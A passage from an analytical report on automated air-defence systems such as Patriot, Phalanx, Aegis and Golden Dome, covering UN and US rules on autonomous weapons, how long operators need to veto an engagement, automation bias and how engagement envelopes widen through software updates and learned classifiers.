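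Congress may impose its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) describes a draft defence bill that would write the existing review process into law. The bill would also require a way for operators to intervene in or end an engagement, records of the data and logic behind target selection, and a central store of reports on failures and near misses. The House version is less specific and defers more to the Pentagon.

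For air defences, the store of near-miss records could be the most useful of these, because it would also include mistaken shots that a limit prevented. The draft would also give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the Pentagon has proposed to cut by two-thirds.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed in April 2026 that the law guarantee a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. The proposal excludes time-critical defensive systems, so it would hardly affect air defence. A subsonic missile covers 1.5 km in five seconds, which explains the exclusion. Five seconds may also be a weak safeguard, since an Iron Dome crew reportedly had that long in 2018 when the system fired at machine-gun bullets.

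### The UN talks and the Red Cross

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty with 128 parties. The treaty's expert group agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of targets such weapons engage and the duration and scope of their operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*.

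A later draft, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), is more detailed. It calls for limits on the scale of an operation, including the types of targets, duration, area and number of engagements. It would also prohibit a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention.

The group's chair told a later meeting that the group had adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to a United Nations transcript, the person who introduced him said the group had agreed on elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature". Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) calls the report "significantly watered down". The limits in the December draft may therefore be stronger than the ones states finally accepted.

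In November the parties met to decide what to do with the report. Seven countries had proposed negotiations on binding rules, but any single country can block a decision. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, recounts how the wording weakened overnight until Russia would accept it. "Negotiate" became "elaborate", and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" disappeared. Løvold writes for a group that campaigns for a treaty, but ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) also reports that the parties agreed to two more years of talks without committing to binding rules.

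Since 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross has proposed binding law that would ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict. For all other autonomous weapons, the law would limit the targets, for example to objects that are military by nature, and the duration, area and scale of use. It would also limit the situations in which they may be used, for example to places without civilians, and require effective human supervision. Associated Press' *UN warns world is 'dangerously close' to letting machines autonomously target* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the Red Cross and the UN renewed their joint call for bans and restrictions, again without asking for a blanket ban.

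For a missile battery or warship already in service, the texts would have these effects:

| Text | Position in early December 2026 | Effect on a fielded air defence |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | In force, with an update ordered | Little change, as crewed ships and bases keep their exemption from senior review |
| Senate draft | Not law | Records of how the system selects targets, and reports of near misses |
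| UN draft of December 2025 | Not binding, with talks to continue until 2028 | Limits on duration and number of engagements, as well as on targets and area |
| Red Cross proposal | A proposal | Similar limits, and possibly no automatic fire where civilians are present |

The Red Cross's restriction on situations of use could be the hardest for air defence to meet. An incoming missile is a military object, but a C-RAM gun may shoot it down over a town, and a Patriot interceptor exploded above houses in Bahrain in 2026. A strict rule against automatic fire near civilians would rule out using it in some of the places where people most need protection. A looser rule might require commanders to weigh the harm from falling debris and failed interceptors against the damage the attack would do.

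The UN draft's limit on the number of engagements would add a condition that the envelopes described so far lack. Suppose a ship's computer may engage four tracks automatically and must then return to semi-automatic mode. If a broken IFF interrogator made ten returning aircraft look like attackers, the computer could engage at most four of them before a person had to approve each shot. In a raid by 12 missiles, however, it would also need approval to engage the last eight. Phalanx already has a crude limit of this kind, because its magazine holds only about ten two-second bursts.

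States that operate automatic defences have objected to new obligations in general, not to these particular limits. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, consider existing law sufficient. According to another United Nations transcript, Turkey, whose navy uses Phalanx, told the expert group that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use.

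Turkey's second point is reasonable for air defence, since constant direct control would rule out automatic mode even against a missile seconds from impact. The December draft would require limits, most of which commanders already set, and does not appear to require constant control. Existing law requires commanders to take precautions to spare civilians, but it doesn't specify how long a gun may stay in automatic mode. The draft would at least require them to set a duration, though a commander could probably comply by writing "until the attack ends".

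## The operator's power to stop an engagement

An operator at the console can usually still stop an engagement during automatic fire, however long the commander allows that mode to run. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005) reproduces a ten-level scale of automation by the engineer Thomas Sheridan. At level five, the computer acts only if the operator approves, as in semi-automatic mode. At level six, it gives the operator a limited time to object and then acts, as in automatic mode. Unlike the envelope's other limits, which need no further action once a crew has set them, this veto works only if the operator acts in time.

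### How long a veto takes

Stopping a wrong shot takes five steps. The times below are invented, but both checking times fall within the 10 to 60 seconds allowed for verifying and identifying a target in Bertuccelli's student presentation at MIT.

| Step | What has to happen | Alert crew | Surprised crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | An operator sees that the system is about to engage a track | 3 s | 10 s |
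| Doubt | The operator suspects that the computer is wrong | 5 s | 10 s |
| Check | The crew looks for evidence from another source | 15 s | 40 s |
| Decide | Somebody with the authority chooses to stop | 5 s | 10 s |
| Order | The order reaches the person at the switch, who obeys it | 7 s | 10 s |
| Total | | 35 s | 80 s |

Checking takes longest and depends most on equipment. A Patriot crew can challenge the aircraft again over IFF, call up the track's flight history or ask another unit. The crew that shot down the British Tornado in 2003 had fewer options. Their battery had not loaded the codes for Mode 1, the IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, and the Ministry of Defence lists this among the causes of the shootdown. Mode 1 might not have helped, because a power failure had probably stopped the Tornado's transponder from replying in any mode.

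The next table shows how long a crew could delay launching and still intercept a real attacker. The figures for the two Iraqi ballistic missiles add the time for verifying the target back to the earlier estimate of the time left for asking permission, because verification counts as part of the delay here. The figures for the sea-skimming missiles use the radar horizon and the hypothetical interceptor from the first section.

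| Attacker | Longest possible delay | Alert crew (35 s) | Surprised crew (80 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Al Hussein, 6 to 7 minutes' flight | 290 to 350 s | In time | In time |
| Al Samoud, 3 to 4 minutes' flight | 110 to 170 s | In time | In time |
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 55 s | In time | Too late |
| Sea-skimming missile at twice the speed of sound | 15 s | Too late | Too late |

Even a surprised crew would have time to veto an engagement against a ballistic missile, provided that the radar detects the missile soon after launch. But a system in automatic mode does not wait for that time to run out before it fires. The Drone Wars report gives about six seconds from detection to engagement for several close-in systems, and nine to ten seconds for the Russian S-400. If a Patriot battery fired ten seconds after a track appeared, neither crew in the table could stop it from firing, although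 against an Al Hussein they would otherwise have had about five minutes to decide.

Designers could build in a delay of 35 seconds, which would let the alert crew use their veto and still leave time to intercept either ballistic missile. With the same delay, a ship would lose one of its three shots at the subsonic sea-skimmer and could no longer intercept the supersonic one with missiles. A delay therefore suits a Patriot battery much better than a ship's close defences.

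### Aborting a missile in flight

Patriot operators can also abort an interceptor after launch, according to Hawley. If the interceptor launches at ten seconds and flies for 30, the deadline for a veto moves from ten seconds to 40, which the alert crew just meets. A Phalanx gunner can cut a burst short but cannot recall rounds already fired.

Aborting an engagement takes more resolve than withholding fire. Hawley doubts that the Patriot crew who shot down the US Navy F/A-18 in 2003 ever knew for certain they had engaged an aircraft. An Army board wanted to reprimand the tactical director for not aborting, but that would have meant giving up a shot at what looked like a ballistic missile heading for friendly forces.

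Investigators were more lenient about the Tornado. American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that US Central Command found no negligence and that nobody had been disciplined. But according to the British account, the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute before they fired, whereas the director in the F/A-18 case had only the interceptors' flight time to correct the mistake.

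People may fail to stop an engagement even when they have enough time. In the Gettysburg shooting of 2024, the officer in charge of the carrier group's watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes.

### The 1992 warning

Hawley had argued more than a decade before the 2003 Patriot shootings that crews would struggle to intervene. In 1992, while working with the air defence school at Fort Bliss, Texas, he urged the people who developed Patriot and its training to be cautious with automatic mode. He "got nowhere", as he puts it, and wrote a paper applying the research on people and automation to air defence. He later gave it to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry into the shootings. A technical specialist on the inquiry team told him that the paper had predicted everything that happened to Patriot in the war.

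That is Hawley's own recollection, and the version he published with two colleagues in 2005 refers to the 2003 war, so it cannot show exactly what he wrote in 1992. But a printed report from the time supports him. *Research Directions for Humans in Control of Automated Air Defense* (Hawley, 1994), which covers work from October 1992 to September 1993, warns that operators who have handed tasks to a computer may be slow to detect an abnormal situation, may take too long to decide what to do, and may lose their skills until they cannot step in quickly enough.

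The 1994 report predicted the kind of failure that occurred, but not that aircraft would look like missiles. Hawley later made the same distinction, writing that specialists in his field predict the kinds of error well but their number and timing badly. The report also proposed a simulator for testing a remedy that would let operators hand individual tasks to the computer when they were busy and take them back later.

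The 2005 version explains why supervising a machine is hard. Even highly motivated people struggle to keep watching an uneventful display for more than about half an hour. Operators notice faults later and take longer to act when they are not controlling the process themselves. Hawley and colleagues also cite a finding that the more reliable an automated system is, the more harm it does when it fails. One likely reason is that an operator who has seen a thousand correct recommendations has little cause to question the next one.

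After the 1991 Gulf War, the Army trained Patriot crews less and assigned less experienced people to them because it thought the war had shown that the automatic mode worked.

### Vigilance, drills and trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to keep operators vigilant. He described their work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his team spent that summer and autumn reading documents from the inquiries, interviewing specialists and watching crews train.

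They traced the problem to Patriot's designers, who had automated what they could and left the rest to operators. Few people had worked out what the rest included or whether operators could do it. Earlier reviews of how soldiers used the system had concentrated on controls, displays and questionnaires. When tests revealed deeper problems, officials tended to call them training issues, and most were never fixed.

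Training did little to prepare Patriot crews for surprises. The Army's inquiry criticised the training for emphasising "rote drills" over judgement, and called Patriot too lethal for crews with such limited training. Units certified soldiers who could perform the routines, and often gave inexperienced people the job of deciding whether to fire.

Vane complained of both a lack of vigilance and "absolute trust in automation". Trust explains the two shootings better than inattention does. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the track and reacted within a minute at most, and the tactical director in the F/A-18 case responded to the false missile as soon as batteries reported it. Both were paying attention but did not doubt what the computer showed them. More alert operators with the same training might have fired sooner.

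A veto can stop a wrong shot only if someone doubts the computer. If crews question one in 20 wrong classifications, they will let at least 95% of the resulting shots go ahead, however much time they have. This helps explain Hawley's conclusion that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice. He is no longer sure what adequate training would be, because people are so bad at supervising machines.

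### The Defense Science Board's verdict

From August 2003 to June 2004, while the Army was conducting its own investigation, the Defense Science Board examined Patriot's overall performance in the war. It judged the missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot units engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. The board counted eight engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success, and none of the missiles did any damage.

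It blamed the attacks on friendly aircraft on three shortfalls:

- Mode 4, the encrypted IFF mode, "performed very poorly", as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Patriot, Aegis and the Air Force's radar aircraft did not share and match their tracks well enough, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating methods, displays and software suited heavy missile attacks better than the war it was in.

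The board recommended repairing Mode 4, adding protection such as safe return corridors, improving the shared air picture and giving operators more control over major actions. Hawley quotes two unclassified passages from the full report, one calling for a "man-in-the-loop" philosophy in place of a fully automated one and the other for training on confusing scenarios with "unbriefed surprises".

These recommendations depend on one another. With more control but no better information, a crew would have more time to decide, but the symbol on its display would still be wrong. Waiting might still have saved the Tornado, because the computer would probably have reclassified it. The board also expected future wars to bring simultaneous missile and aircraft attacks, in which operators would have more decisions to make and less time for each.

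The Army tried to provide both control and information. In 2006 it tested new Patriot software with a larger command post, similar in concept to an Aegis cruiser's combat information center, that could take over firing decisions from the two people in a van. Mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in the test. The unit had trained poorly for it, so the results may reflect the training more than the new command post.

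By 2017 the Army had accepted that Patriot can be wrong, which Hawley considered perhaps the most important change. The Army was also teaching crews to question the computer's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

### Positive human control

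US law has required since 1987 that ballistic missile defences fire only after an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", according to the Drone Wars report. Officials call the requirement positive human control. Hawley says nobody has clearly defined it and it has had little effect on how the military builds or uses air defences. In his experience, officials consider it met if there is "a warm body at the system's control station".

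A stricter definition could specify how often crews must stop a wrong engagement. Trainers could insert false tracks into routine drills without warning and count how many the crew stops. If a crew stopped 20 out of 20, trainers could be 95% confident that it would fail to stop fewer than about 14% of similar tracks. Showing a failure rate below 1% with the same confidence would take about 300 false tracks without a failure. Trainers would also have to count the real missiles that the crew wrongly refused to engage, because a crew that stopped every engagement would pass the first test.

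### Bode and Watts's catalogue

In their Drone Wars report, Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that Patriot's problems are widespread among air defence systems. They catalogued 28 systems that at least 60 states have used: 11 close-in systems, 11 that defend a wider area and six against ballistic missiles. For each one, they described the automated functions and traced how upgrades had changed them. Where they could, they also recorded how quickly the system responds and how many targets it can handle at once, as rough indicators of human control. They then studied the shooting down of three airliners and the Patriot shootings of 2003.

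Bode and Watts call human control "meaningless" in two senses. Operators in some engagements have too little time and understanding to deliberate, and their role has shrunk over several decades as upgrades gave more tasks to computers. They argue that states have come to accept this smaller role as normal without debating it, which could weaken any treaty that requires human control. Even the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wants such a treaty, had written that Phalanx and Iron Dome seemed to remain under meaningful control because they work within tight limits, target munitions and allow a human override.

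The case studies support the first claim well. Bode and Watts say that operators need to understand how the system works and where it fails, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the system's output. The Patriot crew that fired at the Tornado lacked all three. Gettysburg's new watch lacked at least the first, because nobody had told them the ship's IFF was faulty.

The evidence for a decline over time is weaker. The catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and describes its entries as "more indicative rather than as definite". It includes some systems because they had shot down airliners, so it cannot show how common such failures are. Response time is also an ambiguous indicator. In automatic mode, a six-second response leaves about six seconds for a veto, but in semi-automatic mode, a faster computer gives the crew more time to decide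 before the missile arrives.

Not every system started with strong human control. Phalanx, which entered service in 1980, was built to do everything from search to firing, and Patriot had an automatic mode from the beginning. After 2003 the US military gave people more control over Patriot's shots. But Hawley's history of Patriot supports Bode and Watts's claim that human control has declined, because he describes operators gradually moving from controlling the system to supervising it. The claim is convincing for Patriot up to 2003, but less so for close-in guns such as Phalanx, where people had little control during an engagement from the start.

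### When people make it worse

Human judgement causes wrongful shots too, and some of the best examples are in Bode and Watts's own report. They contrast the Patriot crews' excessive trust with the crew of USS Vincennes, who disregarded correct data in 1988. (They say the ship's instruments showed the airliner descending, but it was climbing.)

Bode and Watts's account of Ukraine International Airlines flight 752 fits their argument less well. An Iranian crew with a Russian-made Tor-M1 system shot the airliner down over Tehran on 8 January 2020. The crew had heard repeated warnings of cruise missiles, could not reach their superiors for permission, and had about ten seconds to interpret the radar. An Iranian commander said the crew mistook the aircraft for a cruise missile. Bode and Watts infer that the system was in manual mode, because an airliner flies too differently from a cruise missile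 to have met the software's criteria. If so, the system would probably not have fired at the airliner in automatic mode.

The case shows that a human decision made in ten seconds, under threat and without outside information, may add very little protection. It is not evidence that automatic mode is safer in general, since Patriot's software made the opposite mistake with the Tornado.

Hawley accepts that a mass of ballistic missiles could overwhelm operators who supervise each engagement too closely, and he favours a high level of automation against such attacks. The S-400 can reportedly engage 36 targets at once. If one operator spent five seconds on each, reviewing them all would take three minutes, long enough for a subsonic missile to fly 54 km. Crews could review targets in groups, but they could then easily miss a friendly aircraft among 35 missiles.

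In *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (2022), the philosopher Jovana Davidovic argues that some systems work better without a person approving each target, and that requiring such approval in those systems for the sake of safety makes no sense. She cites Aegis doctrine, which a captain approves in advance, as another way to exercise human judgement.

She also suspects that much oversight is an illusion. Developers test a weapon together with its operators, and when operators wrongly reject good recommendations, the developers change the display or the training until the operators accept them. An operator steered towards agreement may also accept a bad recommendation. This supports Bode and Watts's diagnosis but not their remedy, in which control at the moment of use is decisive. Rules made in advance are the better safeguard when an attack leaves only seconds, but they cover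 only situations that somebody foresaw. A veto is most useful in situations nobody foresaw, such as a friendly jet with a failed transponder, provided that the crew has time to check.

### Errors that left no record

Clear public examples of an operator stopping a mistaken automatic engagement are hard to find. Hawley mentions reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991 but calls them anecdotal. The technician who ran into a Patriot command post in 2003 shouting at the crew not to shoot may have prevented a mistaken engagement, though it is unclear whether the system was about to fire by itself. Gettysburg's crew targeted a third friendly aircraft and held fire, but the ship was probably not engaging automatically.

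Patriot units apparently stopped firing at false targets in January 1991, once operators decided each shot. This is the best evidence that human decisions help, though repairs to the system may explain part of the improvement. Because operators had to consent before each shot, it does not show how well a veto works.

Without records of the wrong engagements that operators stopped, nobody can calculate how often the veto succeeds. For example, US Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, but the shootings alone don't show whether the system started two wrong engagements and the crews stopped none, or it started 100 and they stopped 98.

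Some of the missing evidence may already exist. Vincennes's computers recorded individual button presses in 1988. If other ships and batteries keep similar recordings, investigators could search them for engagements that crews broke off and check what each target was.

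## How envelopes are changed in service, and how they widen

Crews, commanders and software developers keep changing an engagement envelope after a defence enters service. Each of them controls a different part of it and works at a different speed:

| Who | What they can change | How long it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Captain or battery crew | The mode, the firing inhibit and which stored rules are active | Seconds |
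| Headquarters | Weapons control status, corridors and engagement authority | Hours |
| Specialists ashore | Recommended radar settings and tactics | Hours to days |
| Developer | The software that builds, classifies and identifies tracks | Weeks for an urgent correction, years for a new version |

The help from shore is fairly new. In late 2024, the destroyer USS Stockdale used advice from analysts at a base in San Diego to adjust its radar and tactics before a Houthi attack. It did so at least three times in six to nine hours, according to Defense One's *Shore-based analysts help US warships fine-tune for imminent Red Sea combat* (2025).

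People often make a quick change when the lasting fix would take too long. After a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado in March 2003, the lasting fix was to tighten the classification criteria, but programmers could hardly write and test new ones during a short campaign. Instead, commanders changed the operating mode and put the launchers in standby within days. The faulty criteria stayed in place, and the standby order contributed to the shootdown of a US F/A-18 soon afterwards.

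A software change can also alter the effect of a rule that nobody has edited. Suppose a rule allows automatic fire at tracks faster than 200 m/s, and a friendly fighter is flying at 190 m/s. If the computer's speed estimates have a typical error of 3 m/s, each estimate has about a 0.04% chance of exceeding the limit. The developer then reduces the smoothing so that the computer can follow turning drones, which raises the typical error to 8 m/s. The chance is now about 11%, although the limit is still 200 m/s.

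### Three ways to widen an envelope

The simplest way to widen an envelope is to loosen a setting on purpose. Israel's military did this in 2018, when it made Iron Dome more sensitive during a tense period in Gaza and the system fired at machine-gun bullets. Somebody decides on such a change and can reverse it as quickly as they made it.

Commanders may also tighten their settings when interceptors run short. By July 2026 the Pentagon was warning of dwindling stocks for Patriot and THAAD, another US defence against ballistic missiles. In *The interceptor crisis behind the Iran war pause*, Crissy (2026) asked a former Israeli general how interception policy might change in response. A battery with 60 interceptors, each with a 70% chance of success, can engage 30 missiles and stop about 27 if it fires two at each. If it fires one at each, it can engage 60 and stop about 42, but each missile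 has a 30% chance of getting through instead of 9%. The commander could also keep firing two at each missile and defend fewer places, which would narrow the envelope.

Adding a class of target is a larger step, because the defence may then fire on a track that meets either the old conditions or the new ones. The old conditions no longer protect an object that meets the new ones.

An envelope also widens when crews begin to use an emergency mode every day. The thresholds and software stay the same, but more shots are fired without human consent. Suppose that in automatic mode a system mistakes a friendly aircraft for a threat once every 200 hours on average. A crew that uses the mode for two hours in an emergency runs about a 1% risk of a wrong engagement. If the crew leaves it on for a 30-day campaign, or 720 hours, it can expect 3.6 wrong engagements. That is 360 times the expected number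 for the two-hour emergency, whereas loosening a threshold enough to double the rate of false matches would only double it.

### Patriot's automatic mode

Patriot's automatic mode became routine in this way over about 20 years. An engineer at the main contractor told Hawley that the designers had adapted Patriot's engagement logic from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was designed to intercept the first wave of a nuclear attack at the edge of space, where there were no airliners or returning fighters to avoid. In a nuclear war, almost any risk of a wasted shot was acceptable.

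Patriot worked in lower and much busier airspace. It was given an automatic mode partly because the logic was available and partly because planners thought a mostly automatic defence would be useful in some possible Cold War battles. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the normal way to fight. Hawley's early studies supported the opposite view for aircraft, and the guidance issued with Patriot in 1984 was that units should not use the mode. But only the guidance restricted its use, because the switch stayed on the console.

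From 1988 the Army upgraded Patriot to engage short-range ballistic missiles. These missiles leave so little time to respond that the upgrade strengthened the case for automatic fire. Crews used automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds in January 1991. The results were mixed, since batteries also fired at false targets, and units soon returned the decision to fire to their operators. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds Patriot had destroyed. Even so, Hawley recalls, the Army came home "very full of itself" about Patriot, and its confidence led it to rely on automatic mode.

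Patriot shot down no friendly aircraft in 1991, but this was weak evidence that the mode was safe, because a dangerous system could easily have gone through the war without such a shooting by luck. If a war of that size produces two such shootings on average, and they occur independently, the chance of none is e⁻², or about 14%. If the average is one, the chance is 37%.

By 2003 units routinely kept Patriot in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, and they continued to do so even after the Tornado shooting. Commanders were reluctant to give up a mode that the first guidance had ruled out 19 years earlier. Most of the steps that led to this were defensible by themselves, but Hawley objects that nobody had seriously considered how Patriot's surroundings differed from Safeguard's. The Air Force narrowed the envelope only after the second shooting, when it withdrew the batteries' authority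 to fire.

### Phalanx Block 1B

Phalanx's envelope widened through redesign. The original gun of 1980 could not search very high. Block 1, first installed in 1988, extended its coverage upwards, and a smaller upgrade then allowed it to track manoeuvring targets. These changes helped the gun hit the fast missiles and aircraft that were already its targets. Block 1B, which the U.S. Navy first installed on the frigate USS Underwood in 1999, added small fast boats, helicopters, drones and other slow or hovering aircraft to its targets.

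Several of the gun's limits did not suit these targets:

| Limit | Fast missiles | Boats, helicopters and drones |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum speed | Can be high enough to exclude most other traffic | Close to zero, because a helicopter can hover |
| Height | Above the water | Down to the surface |
| Sensor | Radar | Thermal camera as well as radar |
| Rate of fire | 4,500 rounds a minute | 3,000 rounds a minute |
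| Identity | Speed and course exclude most friends | Someone may need to look at the target |

The Navy has published the sensors and the rates of fire. The real thresholds are secret, so the other rows are inferred from how the targets move. A full magazine lasts 31 seconds at the lower rate of fire and about 20 seconds at the higher rate.

Lowering the minimum speed in automatic mode would have been the easiest change but also the most dangerous, because a fishing boat may well approach a ship at 5 m/s, while hardly any harmless object does so at 300 m/s. Slow targets do leave time for an operator to check them on the thermal camera. A missile at 300 m/s crosses the gun's effective range of 1,490 m in five seconds, while a boat at 40 knots (about 21 m/s) takes 72 seconds. The Navy publicly describes the fully automatic sequence as applying to missiles and high-speed aircraft, so operators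 probably still choose slower targets themselves.

Surface targets also require new limits on where the gun may fire. The gun fires almost horizontally at a boat, so other ships can be in the line of fire. A sector that is safe for firing at a diving missile may therefore be unsafe for firing at a boat on the same bearing.

### Updates in the Red Sea

The Navy now changes the Aegis envelope much faster than it once did. On 19 October 2023, the destroyer USS Carney shot down three cruise missiles launched by the Houthis from Yemen. The Navy's centre for surface warfare tactics then set up a round-the-clock watch to support ships in the region, according to Navy Times' *US Navy making Aegis updates, training changes based on Houthi attacks* (2024). After an engagement, a ship sends the centre its radar and combat system data and a "storyboard" of what the crew saw. Specialists from the Navy,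 from its adviser Johns Hopkins and from Lockheed Martin, which develops Aegis, examine this material, advise the ship immediately and look for software faults to correct.

Getting the data from a ship to the specialists could once take 55 days but now takes 72 hours, an officer says in the Australian Naval Institute's *Red Sea experience is changing warfare education*. By January 2025 the Navy put the time at about 48 hours and had used the whole process 55 times in 15 months, or about once every eight days (Defense Daily's *Red Sea Analysis Loop Proves Importance Of Navy Updates Via Over-The-Air Networks* (2025)).

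Software corrections take longer, reaching the fleet in two weeks to three months, according to Aviation Week's *MDA, U.S. Navy Rapidly Updating Aegis Following Middle East Attacks* (2024). The Navy and its partners sent them to deployed ships before adding them to the standard versions. If that period starts when the data arrive, a two-week correction now reaches a ship 16 days after the engagement instead of 69, and a three-month correction takes 92 days instead of 145. Faster data delivery saves 53 days in both cases, which is a larger share of the total for quick corrections.

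*Software-Defined Warships* (Sherbinin and Gray, 2025) describes how ships received software over the air during combat for the first time in 2024. It adds that Aegis is harder to update on older cruisers, such as USS Gettysburg, because it is closely tied to their hardware.

#### What the Navy altered

The Navy keeps most details of the changes secret. In the Navy Times article, Rear Admiral Wilson Marks, who commanded the tactics centre, said that crews had learned to set up their radars for the region's difficult atmosphere and to look for "certain speed characteristics" of local weapons instead of Chinese or Russian ones. Some ships also had new software against drones. *Radar and tactics modifications help USN forces counter Houthi unmanned threats* (Fabey) reports adjustments to the radars of both ships and aircraft. During the 2026 war with Iran, the Navy sent a further counter-drone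 capability to ships already at sea (Taylor, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*, 2026).

These changes pull the envelope in different directions:

| Change | Probable effect on the envelope |
|---|---|
| Radar settings for the local atmosphere | Narrower, if they produce fewer false tracks |
| Speed settings for Houthi weapons | Wider if they admit slower tracks, narrower if they drop weapons that the Houthis do not have |
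| Software against drones | Wider, if it admits drones that the old criteria missed |
| Repairs to IFF | Narrower, because more friends get the right label |

Layers in the atmosphere can bend radar waves, which may carry them past the normal horizon or leave gaps where the radar detects nothing. The layers can also create false contacts or make a target seem to change direction. Filipoff, in *How the Fleet Forgot to Fight, Pt. 4*, cites a comparison of 20 live-fire exercises in which the distance at which an Aegis radar formed a firm track varied by a factor of three to four. If a missile flies at 300 m/s, the crew has 80 seconds when the radar first tracks it at 24 km, but only 27 seconds at 8 km. A rule that leaves time for human consent in one sea may therefore not do so in another.

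The Navy had already learned this from missile attacks in the Red Sea in 2016. Until then, its best knowledge of the effect had come from simulations and firings in easier conditions off Virginia and southern California. It then updated the doctrine for Aegis and its radar and sent teams to every ship that was deployed or about to deploy. In 2024 Marks still listed radar settings among the main lessons, which suggests that crews need to keep relearning them.

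#### The IFF fault

The Navy had been analysing its Red Sea engagements for 14 months when the cruiser Gettysburg, with unreliable IFF, shot down a US fighter in December 2024. It discovered only after the shootdown that the underlying software problem, which an officer described to TWZ as "across the board", affected more than cruisers.

The fault had widened the envelope without anyone deciding to. A rule that permits fire at any track "not identified as a friend" also covers friendly aircraft whose replies fail to reach the computer. Repairing the software restores the intended envelope.

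The reviews probably missed the fault because they began with engagements. When a ship shoots down a drone, a friend's missing IFF reply has no effect on the result, so analysts have little reason to look for it. The reviews also depended on crews to report trouble, which Gettysburg's crew had not done that evening. A review that started from every lost reply, whether or not anyone fired, would have had a better chance of finding the fault.

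By December 2025 the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on correcting Aegis deficiencies, including IFF and other software faults, and had started 15 training initiatives. The experience of the more than 30 ships that took part in the fighting had revealed several problems. The IFF repair was still under way, since the officer said the Navy was "on a path" to clearing the backlog.

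### Golden Dome's stated limits

The United States is deciding how much automatic fire to allow in Golden Dome, its planned missile defence for the whole country. The programme's director, Guetlein (2026), set no limit on automatic engagement in his written testimony to the Senate in April, *Statement by General Michael A. Guetlein*. But in September he said the system can be "100% human-in-the-loop" in peacetime and move towards more automation as the threat accelerates. Gopalaswamy and Dant (2026), who quote him in *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire*, support the programme and think a large attack would leave no time for a human decision on each shot.

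Guetlein's limit loosens when the system is most likely to fire. That is reasonable, but it requires a decision about when the threat has accelerated and when it has passed. If software makes that decision from the same tracks the system would shoot at, one error can both switch on automatic fire and supply the targets. For example, if there is a 1% chance each year of a false raid appearing on the screens, and an independent 1% chance that the system is wrongly in automatic mode at that moment, the two will coincide on average once in 10,000 years. If the false raid itself triggers automatic mode, they will coincide on average once in 100 years.

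The Army has a different kind of limit in mind for its part. Major General Frank Lozano, who ran its missile programmes, told Defense News' *Army looks to artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) how it would automate decisions about firing:

1. List what operators do at each console and launcher.
2. Identify the data that prompt each action.
3. Write down how the data lead to a decision.
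4. Program AI to make the decision.
5. Set "trigger points" at which the software must return the decision to a person.

How well this works depends on what the trigger points test. If the software hands back only low-confidence cases, it will keep those it has misclassified with high confidence. The US Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado saw a definite symbol for an anti-radiation missile on their screen because the computer had misidentified the aircraft. It would be safer to base triggers on recorded facts, for example by returning the decision whenever a track is in a friendly corridor or the system has already fired at four targets.

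Lozano also wants fewer people at the launchers. A launcher now has a crew of at least two or three soldiers. Some Golden Dome launchers might instead sit in containers or in the ground, with status checks only every couple of weeks, so fewer people would be there to notice that a launcher was in the wrong state.

Lisa Porter, a former senior Pentagon official, wants to go further and argues that Golden Dome's command system must be fully autonomous (Sherman, 2025, *Golden Dome requires fully autonomous battle management, former DOD official says*). Her argument is strongest for interceptors in orbit that must hit a missile during the few minutes its motors burn, and weaker for the later layers, which have more time. Aegis can already give each kind of target its own setting, and Golden Dome could do the same for each layer.

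### Learned classifiers

The Pentagon also wants AI to help decide what each track is. Industry briefings for Golden Dome in August 2025 included an "AI-Enabled Fire Control Concept", according to slides obtained by Defense One (2025). A year later, the Pentagon was looking for AI to interpret the confusing picture that missile defences face (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*).

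Widening is harder to notice with a learned classifier, which derives its criteria from examples, than with older software, which uses tests that programmers wrote. An officer can see that someone has lowered a minimum speed from 100 m/s to 40 m/s. But suppose a classifier gives each track a threat score from 0 to 1, and the defence may fire at anything above 0.90. The current version gives a returning fighter with a dead transponder a score of 0.60. After developers retrain the classifier on new examples of drones, it gives the same fighter 0.92. The fighter is now inside the envelope, even though the threshold is still 0.90.

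Fixed limits on height, speed and sector can contain this problem. The defence cannot fire at a track that the system places outside those limits, even if the classifier misidentifies it. The limits help less against slow drones, because the system then has to rely on the classifier to tell drones from helicopters.

### Retesting a change

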